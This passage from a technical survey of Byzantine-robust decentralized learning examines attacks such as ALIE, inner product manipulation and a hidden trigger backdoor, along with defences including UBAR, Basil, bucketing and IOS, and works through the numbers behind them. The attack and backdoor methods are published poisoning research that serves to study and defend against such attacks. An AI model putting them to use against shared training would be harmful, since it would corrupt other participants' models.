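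The choice of attack limits what all of these results show. Random vectors are close to the crude attacker of the running example, since most of their coordinates fall outside the honest range, where trimming is designed to remove them. The theory allows Byzantine nodes to coordinate, use what the honest nodes hold, and send different vectors to different neighbours, but the nodes in these experiments did none of this. They also made up only 4% or 8% of the network. By 2022, researchers working on learning with a server had already defeated trimming with small, coordinated deviations that stay within the honest range.

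## Attacks that stay within the honest spread, and UBAR's answer (2018–2021)

Such deviations can pass unnoticed because honest models also differ from one another. Each node computes its gradient on its own random batch, so even with IID data the models scatter around their average. A defence has to tolerate some scatter to avoid discarding honest models, and an attacker can hide harmful models within it. Three papers from 2018 and 2019 showed how much damage such an attacker can do. All three study learning with a server, but their attacks target the same rules that BRIDGE borrowed for learning without one.

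### A large change in one parameter

Krum compares whole models by Euclidean distance, which adds up squared differences over all parameters. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that this leaves the attacker a margin that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

Suppose honest versions of the digit classifier with 7,840 parameters typically differ from their average by 0.01 in each parameter. An honest model is then $0.01 \times \sqrt{7840} \approx 0.89$ from the average. An attacker can send the average itself with a single parameter changed by 0.89. This model is no farther from the average than an honest one, but the changed parameter is off by nearly 90 times the usual deviation.

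One badly wrong parameter can push a neural network's training into a region that ordinary gradient steps do not escape. In a test on MNIST, a model attacked for 50 epochs remained ineffective for the next 950.

Trimming stops this attack because the changed value is an obvious outlier in its own coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed Bulyan, which adds trimming to Krum.

### Small changes in every parameter

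Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, spread the change over all parameters instead. In their attack, known as ALIE, every corrupted machine sends the same model, whose value in coordinate $k$ is

$$[x_{mal}]_k = \mu_k + z\,\sigma_k$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, and $z$ is a small number. With IID data, the attackers can estimate both quantities from the models their own machines would have sent, so they don't need to see any honest model.

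Baruch and colleagues set $z$ to the largest number of standard deviations from the mean at which the attackers can still control the median. Suppose 24 of 50 machines are corrupt. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest values above their own. In a normal distribution, about 4% of values, or two in 50, lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If all 24 attackers send $\mu_k + 1.75\,\sigma_k$, the median will probably be their value.

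A smaller group can do harm without controlling the median. Suppose that 10 of 51 machines are corrupt, $z = 1$, and the honest values follow a normal distribution. About 6.5 of the 41 honest values then lie above the attackers'. BRIDGE drops the ten largest values, which include those 6.5 and only 3.5 of the attackers' ten, and the ten smallest, which are all honest. The mean of the remaining values is about 0.30 standard deviations too high, compared with 0.20 under plain averaging. As in the running example, trimming increases the influence of an attacker who stays within the honest range.

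Krum does even worse. At $z = 1$, the malicious model is about as far from each honest model as the honest models are from one another. The attackers all send the same model, so the distance between their copies is zero, which lowers their scores and makes Krum likely to select one of them.

Baruch and colleagues tested ALIE with $z = 1$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used 51 machines, a fifth of them corrupt. Without an attack, their network reached 59.6% accuracy.

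| Aggregation rule | Drop in accuracy under ALIE |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

The drops must be proportions of the original accuracy, since no rule could lose 66 percentage points from 59.6%. Krum therefore ended near 20% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The trimmed mean in this test keeps the values closest to the median, while BRIDGE drops a fixed number from each end. Baruch and colleagues report similar results for all such variants.

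Plain averaging did best because it diluted the attackers' model with all the honest ones. But averaging is still not a defence, since one corrupted machine could send an extreme model while the others continue with ALIE. Baruch and colleagues suggest this combination for an attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses.

ALIE does more damage when the honest models are further apart. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every machine's parameters by one standard deviation, with no defence, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10. MNIST's digits are easier to learn, so the machines' parameters are closer together and one standard deviation is a smaller change. The conference version of *A Little Is Enough* states that the attack requires high enough variance between the machines' gradients.

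The spread among honest updates can also hide a backdoor, which makes a model misclassify only inputs that carry a mark the attacker chose. With 12 of 51 machines corrupt and a shift of at most about 0.2 standard deviations, Baruch and colleagues trained models to label any image with a bright square in one corner as class 0. Under the trimmed mean, the backdoor worked on every marked MNIST image and on 80.7% of marked CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point on MNIST and by four points on CIFAR-10, a loss that the owner of a new model could easily miss.

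### Reversing the direction of training

A month after ALIE, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) introduced inner product manipulation (IPM) in *Fall of Empires*. The inner product of two vectors is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. A small gradient step lowers the loss as long as the combined gradient has a positive inner product with the true gradient, so the attackers try to make that product negative. Xie and colleagues proved and confirmed experimentally that such attacks can break the coordinate-wise median and Krum.

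Small values can be enough for this. Suppose five honest machines compute gradients of −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for one parameter, with a mean of 0.1. Two attackers each send −0.05, which is the honest mean multiplied by −0.5. The median of the seven values is −0.05, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. Krum with $b = 2$ also selects −0.05. The trimmed mean with $b = 2$ averages −0.05, −0.05 and 0.1 to get 0, so the parameter doesn't move. Plain averaging gives 0.057, which is still in the right direction.

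The attack works here because the honest gradients differ from one another by much more than the size of their mean. This is common when batches are small, and also late in training, when the mean gradient is close to zero. In decentralized learning, where nodes exchange models, an attacker can get the same effect by sending a model that has taken a small step in a direction that increases the loss.

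### Why small shifts add up

The defences that Baruch and colleagues studied treat each round separately, and in a single round a shift of 0.30 standard deviations can pass for random error. But honest errors point in different directions from round to round and partly cancel, while the attackers can push the same way every time. The average of 41 honest values has a random error of about 0.16 standard deviations. Over 100 rounds, these errors add up to about 1.6 standard deviations, while the attackers' shifts add up to 30.

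The drift eventually stops, because the honest gradients oppose it more strongly as the model gets worse. If the loss has a single minimum, training settles some distance from it, where the honest gradients cancel the shift on average. A neural network may end up somewhere else entirely, as El Mhamdi and colleagues found on MNIST.

Removing the server makes attacks easier in some ways. Averaging with a few neighbours never brings the honest models into full agreement, and their disagreement widens the spread within which a malicious model can go undetected. An attacker can also send each neighbour a different model, fitting $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ to what that neighbour receives from everyone else.

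Guo and colleagues propose testing how well each received model performs. They object to relying on a record of each neighbour over many rounds, because an attacker can behave well at first and send malicious models only in the last iterations.

### UBAR, step by step

Guo and colleagues posted their method in 2020 as MOZI and later renamed it UBAR, short for uniform Byzantine-resilient aggregation rule. Zeno, an earlier defence for learning with a server, also tests performance, by evaluating each update on a separate validation set. A server often has no data for this, but a node in a decentralized network always does, because it trains on its own data.

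In each round, node $i$ receives its neighbours' models, draws a random batch from its data, and then does the following:

1. It measures the Euclidean distance from its own model to each neighbour's and keeps the closest ones. The fraction it keeps, $\rho_i$, is the share of its neighbours that it assumes to be honest.
2. It computes the loss of its own model and of each remaining model on the batch, and keeps the models whose loss is no higher than its own.
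3. It averages the models that pass both tests. If none passes the loss test, it takes the one with the lowest loss.
4. It mixes the result, $R_i^t$, with its own model and takes a gradient step on the same batch:

$$x_i^{t+1} = \alpha x_i^t + (1-\alpha) R_i^t - \eta\, g_i(x_i^t)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much of its own model the node keeps. The distance test takes little compute and leaves fewer models for the loss test, which takes more. The loss test is meant to catch malicious models that are close enough to pass the distance test.

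For the running example, let $\rho_i = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and let the loss on node $i$'s batch be $(x - 0.6)^2$. The node's own model, 0.50, has a loss of 0.01. The node has five neighbours, so it keeps the four models closest to its own.

When the crude attacker sends 9.0, the distance test removes it. Among the honest models, 0.55 and 0.61 have a lower loss than the node's own model, and 0.40 and 0.48 have a higher loss. The node averages the two lower-loss models to get 0.58, then averages that with its own 0.50 to get 0.540.

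The hidden attacker gets further:

| Model received | Distance from 0.50 | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.0144 | fails the loss test |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | kept |
| 0.41 (attacker) | 0.09 | 0.0361 | fails the loss test |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.0400 | fails the loss test |
| 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.0001 | too far away |

The node mixes 0.55 with its own model and gets 0.525. The loss test rejects the attacker but also two honest neighbours. The distance test has already removed the neighbour with the lowest loss, because the attacker took its place among the four closest.

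Without an attack, plain averaging would take the node to 0.507. Under the crude attack, UBAR ends slightly farther from that value than trimming (0.540 against 0.535), and under the hidden attack it ends slightly closer (0.525 against 0.485). But UBAR moves the node towards models that suit its own data rather than towards the average. If all nodes draw data from the same distribution, a model that suits one of them should suit the others too.

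Guo and colleagues consider the node's own model a safer reference than the neighbours' mean or median because Byzantine nodes can never manipulate it. This is true within a single round, but over many rounds the node's model incorporates what it has accepted from its neighbours, so an attacker who repeatedly passes the tests can also shift the reference.

A node can detect only damage that affects its own batch. A backdoor like the one in *A Little Is Enough* hardly changes the loss on ordinary images, so the loss test has little to detect. Guo and colleagues did not test UBAR against backdoors.

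### Tests against three attacks

Guo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 30 honest nodes, and linked each pair of nodes with probability 0.4 (the connection rate). They added Byzantine nodes until these made up 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 of the network, or about 3, 13 and 30 attackers. Every honest node used $\rho_i = 0.4$. They compared UBAR with BRIDGE and with decentralized versions of Krum, the median and Bulyan, all with $\alpha = 0.5$.

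They report the accuracy of the worst honest node. This measure is stricter than the average accuracy that Fang and colleagues reported for BRIDGE, because one node with a ruined model is enough to lower it.

In the Gaussian attack, the Byzantine nodes sent random numbers. Only UBAR produced a correct model on both datasets at every Byzantine ratio. The median, Bulyan and BRIDGE did not converge reliably on CIFAR-10, and Krum failed at a ratio of 0.5.

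In the bit-flip attack, attackers reversed the sign of every parameter before sending their models. UBAR matched training without attackers throughout. At an attacker ratio of 0.3, the median failed on CIFAR-10 and Bulyan failed on MNIST. At 0.5, every method except UBAR failed.

In the third attack, from El Mhamdi and colleagues, the attackers collect the honest models and design one that is hard to tell apart from them. UBAR again succeeded in every case. The median and BRIDGE failed on CIFAR-10 even at an attacker ratio of 0.1, or about three nodes.

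The failures at 0.5 are weak evidence of the rules' relative quality, since the others all assume that fewer than half of the models are malicious, and Bulyan assumes fewer than a quarter. The result for BRIDGE at 0.1 is more informative because it is the first sign in a decentralized test that trimming fails against a few attackers who try to hide, as work on learning with a server had suggested.

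Some details of the comparison favour UBAR. Guo and colleagues set the assumed number of attackers for Krum and Bulyan to the maximum each rule can handle, even when only a tenth of the nodes were Byzantine, so both rules ran with more pessimistic settings than that case required.

Oddly, some of the rival rules also failed without any attackers. With 50 honest nodes, the median did not converge on either dataset. With 30 honest nodes and a connection rate of 0.6, neither the median nor BRIDGE produced correct models. Fang and colleagues did not see such failures with either rule in their MNIST tests on 50 nodes. CIFAR-10, the worst-node measure and the mixing weight may explain part of the difference, but none of them obviously explains why trimming would fail among honest nodes with IID data. BRIDGE's failures under attack may therefore have causes besides the attack.

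Guo and colleagues cite ALIE among the sophisticated attacks that defeat distance-based rules, but they did not test UBAR against ALIE or IPM. The loss test might well stop both attacks when they cause visible damage. It is less certain to stop a shift small enough to disappear in the noise of a 256-image batch.

UBAR's cost is moderate. Guo and colleagues timed one iteration on CIFAR-10 with 30 nodes at a connection rate of 0.4, so that each node had about 12 neighbours:

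| Method | Aggregation time per iteration (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.26 |
| BRIDGE | 0.43 |
| UBAR | 0.55 |
| Krum | 4.36 |
| Bulyan | 16.22 |

UBAR was about 8 times faster than Krum and 30 times faster than Bulyan. It compares each neighbour only with the node itself, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of neighbours. Krum and Bulyan compare the neighbours with one another. The training step took only 0.04 to 0.05 seconds in all cases. By this measure, a node running UBAR spends more than ten times as long combining models as learning from its data.

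### How many attackers UBAR can resist

Guo and colleagues claim that UBAR lets every honest node train a correct model despite "an arbitrary number of faulty nodes", but their experiments only test cases where up to half the nodes are faulty. The paper proves how much computation the rule needs, but it has no theorem showing that the honest models converge, regardless of the number of attackers. The claim also depends on three conditions.

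The honest subgraph must be connected, as for every method in this field. This requirement is strong when any number of attackers can be placed anywhere, because each additional Byzantine node may cut some honest nodes off from the others.

Each node also needs a suitable $\rho_i$. If it sets $\rho_i$ above the true share of honest neighbours, some attackers are certain to pass the distance test. Guo and colleagues expect nodes to assess the threat before training. If a node cannot do so, they advise assuming that only one neighbour is honest and setting $\rho_i$ to one divided by the number of neighbours.

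In this cautious setting, the node keeps only the closest model, and an attacker who knows the node's model can always make its own model the closest. The loss test offers no protection. If the attacker's model has a higher loss than the node's own, no candidate passes, so the node takes the best candidate, and the attacker's model is the only one. The attacker must stay closer than the nearest honest neighbour, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ it can move the node by at most half that distance in a round, but it can do so in every round.

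A similar problem arises when at least half of a node's neighbours are Byzantine. If $\rho_i$ does not exceed the honest share, there are enough attackers to fill every place in the distance test with exact copies of the node's own model. Each copy has a distance of zero and the same loss as the original, so it passes both tests. The node then averages its model with itself and in effect trains alone.

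In the experiments with a Byzantine ratio of 0.5 and $\rho_i = 0.4$, many nodes would have been vulnerable to this tactic, but none of the three attacks used it. Copies do not corrupt the node's model, so UBAR may still protect it from the worst outcomes. But they remove the benefit of having neighbours, and no $\rho_i$ that does not exceed the honest share can prevent this once the attackers are in the majority.

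The remaining condition is IID data, because a high loss is evidence of malice only if an honest neighbour's model should do well on the node's own examples. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that with non-IID data a node can hardly distinguish a malicious neighbour from an honest one that learned from different examples. They call defence in this case challenging and leave it to future work.

### Basil: choosing one model along a ring

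*Basil* (Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2021) extends loss-based selection and drops both the distance test and the averaging. Its nodes are arranged in a ring and train one after another. The ring only sets the order of turns, because any two nodes are assumed to be able to reach each other over the internet.

When its turn comes, a node holds the latest models from the $S$ nodes before it. It computes each model's loss on a batch of its own data, takes one gradient step from the model with the lowest loss, and sends the result to the next $S$ nodes. If $S = b + 1$, at least one of the stored models comes from an honest node, even when all $b$ attackers are consecutive.

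With a random order, a smaller $S$ is usually enough. For 100 nodes with 33 attackers, Elkordy and colleagues show that $S = 10$ leaves a probability of at most about 0.0005 that ten attackers are in a row. This calculation assumes that the attackers cannot influence their positions. In Basil, every node generates the order from a common seed, and the paper suggests using the number of nodes as that seed. An attacker who could predict the order and choose which machines to corrupt might take ten consecutive positions.

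Unlike UBAR, Basil comes with a convergence theorem. It requires IID data and a convex loss. After $T$ gradient steps by honest nodes, the expected loss of the average model exceeds the minimum by at most

$$\frac{L\,\lVert x^0 - x^*\rVert^2}{2T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{L}$$

where $x^0$ is the starting model, $x^*$ the best one, $L$ a limit on how sharply the loss curves, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the gradients. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not.

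The proof relies on the claim that every Byzantine model has a higher expected loss than every honest one. This is false if attackers can send anything, because one could send a copy of an honest model. A Byzantine model with an equally low loss wouldn't reduce ordinary accuracy, so the proof may be repairable for that case. The gap matters more for backdoors, because a model with a low loss can still contain one.

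Elkordy and colleagues compared Basil with UBAR on CIFAR-10, using IID data and 100 nodes, 67 of them honest. The attackers sent random numbers, reversed the signs of randomly chosen layers, or used El Mhamdi and colleagues' attack from the 20th round on. The worst honest node's accuracy was up to about 16 percentage points higher with Basil than with UBAR. Under the random-number attack, Basil needed about 100 rounds to reach the best accuracy that UBAR achieved in about 500.

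Much of this advantage probably comes from the ring rather than from better filtering, because Basil also learned much faster than UBAR when nobody attacked. Elkordy and colleagues count one full pass around the ring as one round. During a pass, each honest node in turn can add a gradient step to the same model, while in a round of UBAR every node takes one step from its own model. Both methods compute the same number of gradients per round, but the nodes on the ring have to wait for one another. To shorten the wait in large networks, Elkordy and colleagues propose Basil+, which runs several rings in parallel and combines their models at intervals.

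The settings may also have put UBAR at a disadvantage. Elkordy and colleagues describe $\rho = 0.33$ as the Byzantine ratio, but in UBAR this parameter is the share of neighbours that a node keeps. If they ran UBAR with 0.33 as that share, each node discarded two-thirds of its neighbours, though only about one-third were malicious.

When all nodes were honest, selecting by loss made Basil do worse than a plain ring in which each node continues from its predecessor's model. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the loss, so a node sometimes picks an older model and discards the steps that other nodes have since added. A larger $S$ made this worse, but with $S = 2$ training under attack failed every time.

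Basil also depends on IID data. When each node held images of only one class, both Basil and UBAR failed under attack. Elkordy and colleagues fixed this for Basil by having each node anonymously share 5% of its data with all the others before training. This increased communication by only about 4%, but it requires every node to have some data that its owner is willing to share.

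## Why robust rules can stop honest nodes from agreeing (2022)

UBAR and Basil failed when attackers joined a network whose nodes held different data. Two papers from 2022 showed that robust rules can fail even when every node is honest. A rule that ignores outliers may ignore an honest node whose data or position in the network is unusual, and the nodes may then never agree on one model. Learning with a server avoids this problem, because the server sends every machine the same combined model.

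### Two cliques and one link

He and colleagues trained models on a dumbbell network of 20 honest nodes, split into two groups of ten, A and B. Each node is linked to every other node in its group, so each group is a clique, and a single link joins the two cliques. The researchers compare this to continents that have dense networks of their own but only an undersea cable between them.

They tested the trimmed mean, UBAR and the geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the models. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median.

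In the first test, clique A held MNIST images of the digits 0 to 4 and clique B held 5 to 9. He and colleagues averaged the models in clique A and measured the averaged model's accuracy on all ten digits. Under all three rules, accuracy stopped at about 50%, roughly what a model can score if it has learned only half the digits. Accuracy did not stall there under plain averaging or under ClippedGossip, He and colleagues' own rule, which limits how far a neighbour can move a node's model without discarding any neighbour.

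With all three rules, clique A learns nothing from clique B because only one node in A receives a model from B. Suppose the models have one parameter, which is 0 throughout clique A and 1 throughout clique B. That node then receives nine 0s and one 1. The trimmed mean with $b = 1$ drops the 1, and the geometric median is 0. In UBAR, a model that has learned only the digits 5 to 9 has a high loss on the digits 0 to 4, so it fails the loss test even if it passes the distance test.

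Plain averaging moves the same node to 1/11, and its neighbours pick up part of that change in the next round. The cliques converge, but slowly, because the dumbbell's spectral gap is only 0.0154. The difference between them halves about every 45 rounds.

With IID data on MNIST, all the rules did well by this measure, because each clique had enough data of its own. He and colleagues then trained a larger network on CIFAR-10, again with IID data, and compared the average model in each clique with the average model across all 20 nodes. Under the geometric median and the trimmed mean, the clique averages exceeded 80% accuracy, but the overall average stayed below 30%. The two cliques had found different solutions. Two neural networks can do the same task with very different parameters, and averaging those parameters may produce a network that performs poorly.

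The 30% figure measures disagreement between the cliques. No node has to use the overall average, and the nodes in each clique had agreed on a model that worked, so the damage in the IID case is smaller than the figure makes it seem. The damage is much more serious when a good model requires data from both cliques.

He and colleagues ran each setting only once, but the gaps are probably too large to be due to chance. The amount of trimming matters more, and they do not state it. By default, their trimmed mean drops a share of values that depends on the attackers' weight. With no attackers, it would drop nothing and become a plain average, so they must have used a higher setting. This is realistic, because a node that fears one attacker will choose $b = 1$ whether or not the attacker exists. But BRIDGE's theorem does not cover this case. With $b = 1$, a reduced graph may lack the link between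 the cliques, so the dumbbell fails the theorem's condition, as the two triangles did.

### Bucketing and a second link

He and colleagues tried two remedies on the split digits. One was bucketing, in which a node randomly divides the models it receives into small groups of equal size (here, two), averages each group, and applies its robust rule to the averages. The other was to add a second, randomly placed link between the cliques, which raised $\gamma$ from 0.0154 to 0.0286.

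| Change | Trimmed mean | Geometric median | UBAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Bucketing | above 50%, but behind ClippedGossip | 1% better | almost unchanged |
| Second link | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Both | above 50% | above 50% | above 50% |

The second link made plain averaging and ClippedGossip converge faster, as theory predicts, but by itself it did not help the other three rules. A random link usually ends at a node that had no previous link to the other clique. That node now receives one unusual model and rejects it for the same reasons as the nodes on the first link.

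Bucketing averages the unusual model with a model from clique A, which halves its distance from the clique but shrinks the random differences among models by a factor of only about 1.4. Relative to those differences, the unusual model stands out about 30% less. In some coordinates its value may no longer be extreme enough to trim, which would explain why the trimmed mean gained most from bucketing.

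Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, introduced bucketing for learning with a server and proved that existing rules converge on non-IID data when combined with it. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) later identified two weaknesses. An unlucky draw can put similar models in the same bucket, so bucketing is not guaranteed to reduce the differences in every round, even without attackers. Bucketing can also increase the attackers' share. If two of twelve models are malicious and fall in different buckets of two, they corrupt two of the six averages, which raises their share from a sixth to a third.

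### Disagreement on a dense network

The dumbbell is an extreme case, but *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) showed that a dense network can get stuck too. Its example, the two-castle graph, has six honest nodes in two groups of three. Each node is linked to both other nodes in its group and to all but one of the three nodes in the other group.

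Suppose the nodes in the first group hold 0 and those in the second hold 1, and each node's loss is lowest at its own value, so gradient steps change nothing. A node in the first group takes the median of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which includes its own value. The median is 0, so the node stays at 0. The nodes in the second group stay at 1 for the same reason, so the groups never agree. Wu and colleagues say that the geometric median and Krum have the same problem.

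Other rules bring the two groups closer together on the same network. One round of equal-weight averaging would move them to 0.4 and 0.6. BRIDGE's trimmed mean with $b = 1$ would move them to 1/3 and 2/3, because each node drops one 0 and one 1 and averages the rest with its own value.

### How far a rule strays from honest averaging

Wu and colleagues compare each rule with the average that node $i$ would compute if it could leave out its Byzantine neighbours:

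$$\bar{x}_i = \sum_j v_{ij}\, x_j$$

The sum runs over node $i$ and its honest neighbours, and the weights $v_{ij}$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The weights of all honest nodes form the virtual mixing matrix. Like He and colleagues' matrix for the honest subgraph, it is used only in proofs.

Let $A_i$ be the model that the rule actually produces. The contraction constant $\rho$, which is unrelated to UBAR's $\rho_i$, is a number that satisfies

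$$\lVert A_i - \bar{x}_i \rVert \le \rho\, \max_j \lVert x_j - \bar{x}_i \rVert$$

for every honest node, whatever the attackers send. It limits the rule's error to a multiple of the distance between the honest average and the honest model farthest from it. If $\rho = 0$, the rule reproduces the honest average exactly.

In the running example, the honest average is 0.507, and the farthest honest model, 0.40, is 0.107 away. The trimmed mean is between 0.4825 and 0.535 whatever the attacker sends, so its error is at most 0.028, or 27% of that distance. Krum selects 0.41 under the hidden attack, an error of 91% of the same distance. Plain averaging has an error of more than 1,300% under the crude attack, and the attacker can increase it without limit by sending larger numbers.

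These percentages describe one arrangement of honest models, but $\rho$ must hold for every arrangement. It also depends on the virtual weights. Several matrices of these weights may fit the same rule, and Wu and colleagues leave open how to find the best pair of matrix and $\rho$.

### When the best-connected node counts most

A small $\rho$ is not enough if the virtual weights give some nodes more influence than others. Wu and colleagues show this with perfect rules, for which $\rho = 0$, and losses $\frac{1}{2}(x - z_i)^2$, where $z_i$ is the value of $x$ that minimizes node $i$'s loss. The average loss is lowest at the mean of the $z_i$.

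Take the three nodes in a line, A–B–C, with $z$ values of 0, 6 and 0. The best compromise is 2. If every node gives equal weight to itself and its neighbours, the mixing matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its columns sum to 5/6, 4/3 and 5/6 instead of 1. Repeated averaging with this matrix gives the three nodes a lasting influence of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. With suitably shrinking gradient steps, training therefore ends at $6 \times 3/7 \approx 2.57$. All three nodes are honest and agree with one another, but they have minimized the wrong loss, which counts B 1.5 times as much as A or C. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, training ends at 2.

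Most robust rules treat all neighbours alike, so they resemble the equal-weight matrix. The error disappears if every node has the same number of neighbours. As with BRIDGE, uneven weights matter little when the data are IID.

### Two design criteria

Wu and colleagues combine these effects in one bound. For $N$ honest nodes, the squared gradient of the average loss, averaged over a long training run, is at most of order

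$$(\rho^2 N + \chi^2)(1 + \Delta)(\sigma^2 + \zeta^2)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the gradient noise and $\zeta^2$ is the heterogeneity, measured at the most unusual node. The mixing error $\chi^2$ is the average squared difference between the column sums of the virtual matrix and 1. For the three nodes in a line, it is 1/18. The disagreement term $\Delta$ becomes very large as $\rho$ approaches $\lambda/(8\sqrt{N})$, and above that value the proof no longer guarantees that the nodes agree. The quantity $\lambda$ measures connectivity and equals 1 for a fully connected honest network with equal weights.

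A good rule should therefore have a contraction constant below $\lambda/(8\sqrt{N})$ and a doubly stochastic virtual mixing matrix. Wu and colleagues checked existing rules against both criteria. In the table, $\mu$ is the share of Byzantine nodes.

| Rule | Order of $\rho$ in a fully connected network | Can $\rho$ be small enough? | Doubly stochastic on other networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $1+\mu$ | no | not in general |
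| Geometric median | $(1-\mu)/(1-2\mu)$ | no | not in general |
| Krum | grows with the number of nodes | no | not in general |
| Trimmed mean | $\mu(1-\mu)/(1-2\mu)^2$ | yes | not in general |
| ClippedGossip | $\mu$ | yes | yes |
| IOS | $\mu/(1-3\mu)$ | yes | yes |

Of the existing rules, only ClippedGossip, then called self-centered clipping, meets both criteria. The researchers consider its clipping radius hard to choose, and they propose iterative outlier scissor (IOS), which needs only an estimate of the number of Byzantine neighbours.

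The orders in the table omit constant factors. According to *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (2023), the trimmed mean's constant also contains the square root of the number of parameters or of honest nodes, whichever is smaller. The paper also finds that IOS has a smaller constant than either the trimmed mean or self-centered clipping.

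### IOS, step by step

Before training, the nodes set up Metropolis–Hastings weights for the whole network, attackers included. In each round, node $i$ starts with a trusted set that contains its own model and all the models it has received. It then does the following:

1. It computes the weighted average of the trusted set.
2. It removes the model farthest from this average, but never its own.
3. It repeats both steps until it has removed $q_i$ models, where $q_i$ is its estimate of the number of Byzantine neighbours.
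4. It takes the weighted average of the models that remain.

The node recomputes the average after each removal because an extreme model distorts the average and makes other outliers harder to detect. FABA, an earlier rule for servers, works the same way but with equal weights. IOS uses Metropolis–Hastings weights, which make its virtual matrix doubly stochastic.

In the running example with $q_i = 1$, the crude attacker pulls the first average to 1.923. Its value of 9.0 is still much farther from that average than any other, so the node removes it and ends at 0.508, close to the honest average of 0.507. Under the hidden attack, the first average is 0.492. The farthest value is the honest 0.61, so the node removes it and ends at 0.468. This is worse than the trimmed mean's 0.485 because IOS has removed an honest value on one side and nothing on the other.

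IOS can also stop honest nodes from agreeing. On the two-castle graph, $q_i = 1$ lets each node keep one value from the other group, and the groups move from 0 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.75. With $q_i = 2$, each node removes both values from the other group, so the groups stay at 0 and 1. On the dumbbell, $q_i = 1$ already removes the only model that crosses between the cliques, so IOS would fail there as the trimmed mean did.

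### Tests of IOS

Wu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST, using a larger two-castle graph with ten honest and two Byzantine nodes. With IID data, most rules came close to 92% accuracy, but a node training alone also reached 90%, so nodes had little to gain from cooperating. In the non-IID tests, each node held images of a single digit, and a node training alone scored 10%.

The differences are clearest under three of the attacks, sign-flipping, isolation and ALIE. In sign-flipping, an attacker sends the negative of the honest neighbours' average. In isolation, it sends whatever makes a node's weighted average equal the node's own model, so under plain averaging the node learns nothing from its neighbours. The table gives the average accuracy of the honest nodes, in percent, on non-IID data.

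| Rule | No attack | Sign-flipping | Isolation | ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 91.7 | 49.0 | 10.0 | 91.1 |
| Median | 77.6 | 74.6 | 33.4 | 82.0 |
| Geometric median | 89.3 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 88.6 |
| Krum | 17.5 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 82.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.7 | 72.0 | 58.5 | 77.9 |
| ClippedGossip | 91.7 | 49.0 | 86.1 | 91.1 |
| IOS | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 82.8 |

Sign-flipping and isolation barely affected IOS, though they defeated or weakened nearly all the other rules. Wu and colleagues conclude that IOS works well in all their experiments and outperforms the other rules, but the ALIE results do not support this. Under ALIE, IOS lost nine percentage points of accuracy and FABA lost about as much, while plain averaging lost less than one. ALIE's messages lie close to the honest average, so IOS probably removed honest models instead, and each honest model is the only one trained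 directly on its digit.

Without an attack, the geometric median reached 89.3% and the trimmed mean 91.7%, and the nodes ended with almost identical models under both rules. Nodes can therefore get stuck disagreeing on a dense graph, but they usually don't. The dumbbell results depend heavily on the single link.

The mixing error was small. On a graph whose nodes had different numbers of neighbours, IOS reached 90.2% accuracy without an attack, and FABA, with equal weights, reached 89.3%. In random networks with 20 honest nodes, IOS did well with fewer than seven attackers but deteriorated with seven or more.

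These networks are all too small for the theorem that guarantees agreement to apply. IOS provably meets the first criterion only if the $q_i$ largest weights a node gives its neighbours add up to less than about $\lambda/(96\sqrt{N})$. In a fully connected network with equal weights and a single attacker, this requires more than 9,200 honest nodes. The evidence that IOS works on networks of a dozen nodes therefore comes from the tests, and the theory explains which properties are desirable.

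### Is IOS too expensive?

One objection to IOS is that it requires a lot of computation when there are many attackers, because each removal requires a new average and new distances. With 30 neighbours and $q_i = 10$, a node computes $30 + 29 + \dots + 21 = 255$ distances per round, while UBAR's distance test needs 30. With $q_i = 1$, IOS also needs only 30.

The computation is limited, though, because the guarantee for IOS requires the removed neighbours to hold less than a third of the weight, which makes $q_i = 10$ about the maximum here. Krum compares all pairs of neighbours, so it needs 435 distances however many attackers there are. IOS measures at most about 60% as many distances as Krum, which took eight times as long as UBAR in the timings by Guo and colleagues. The difference hardly matters on a sparse network with five or six neighbours per node. The objection is sound for dense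 networks with large models and many suspected attackers.

### Two worlds that look the same

When only one node carries information from another clique, a rule that ignores that node prevents the honest nodes from agreeing, but a rule that accepts its messages must also accept those of an attacker in the same position. He et al. (2022) prove that no rule can avoid both problems.

A single Byzantine node linked to two cliques can fake a third. Clique A receives the same messages whichever of the other two cliques is real, so its answer is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

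The unavoidable error stays at 0.25 as the cliques grow, even though the attacker's share of the network's links falls from 2 of 93 with ten nodes per clique to 2 of about a million with a thousand.

### Measuring the difficulty

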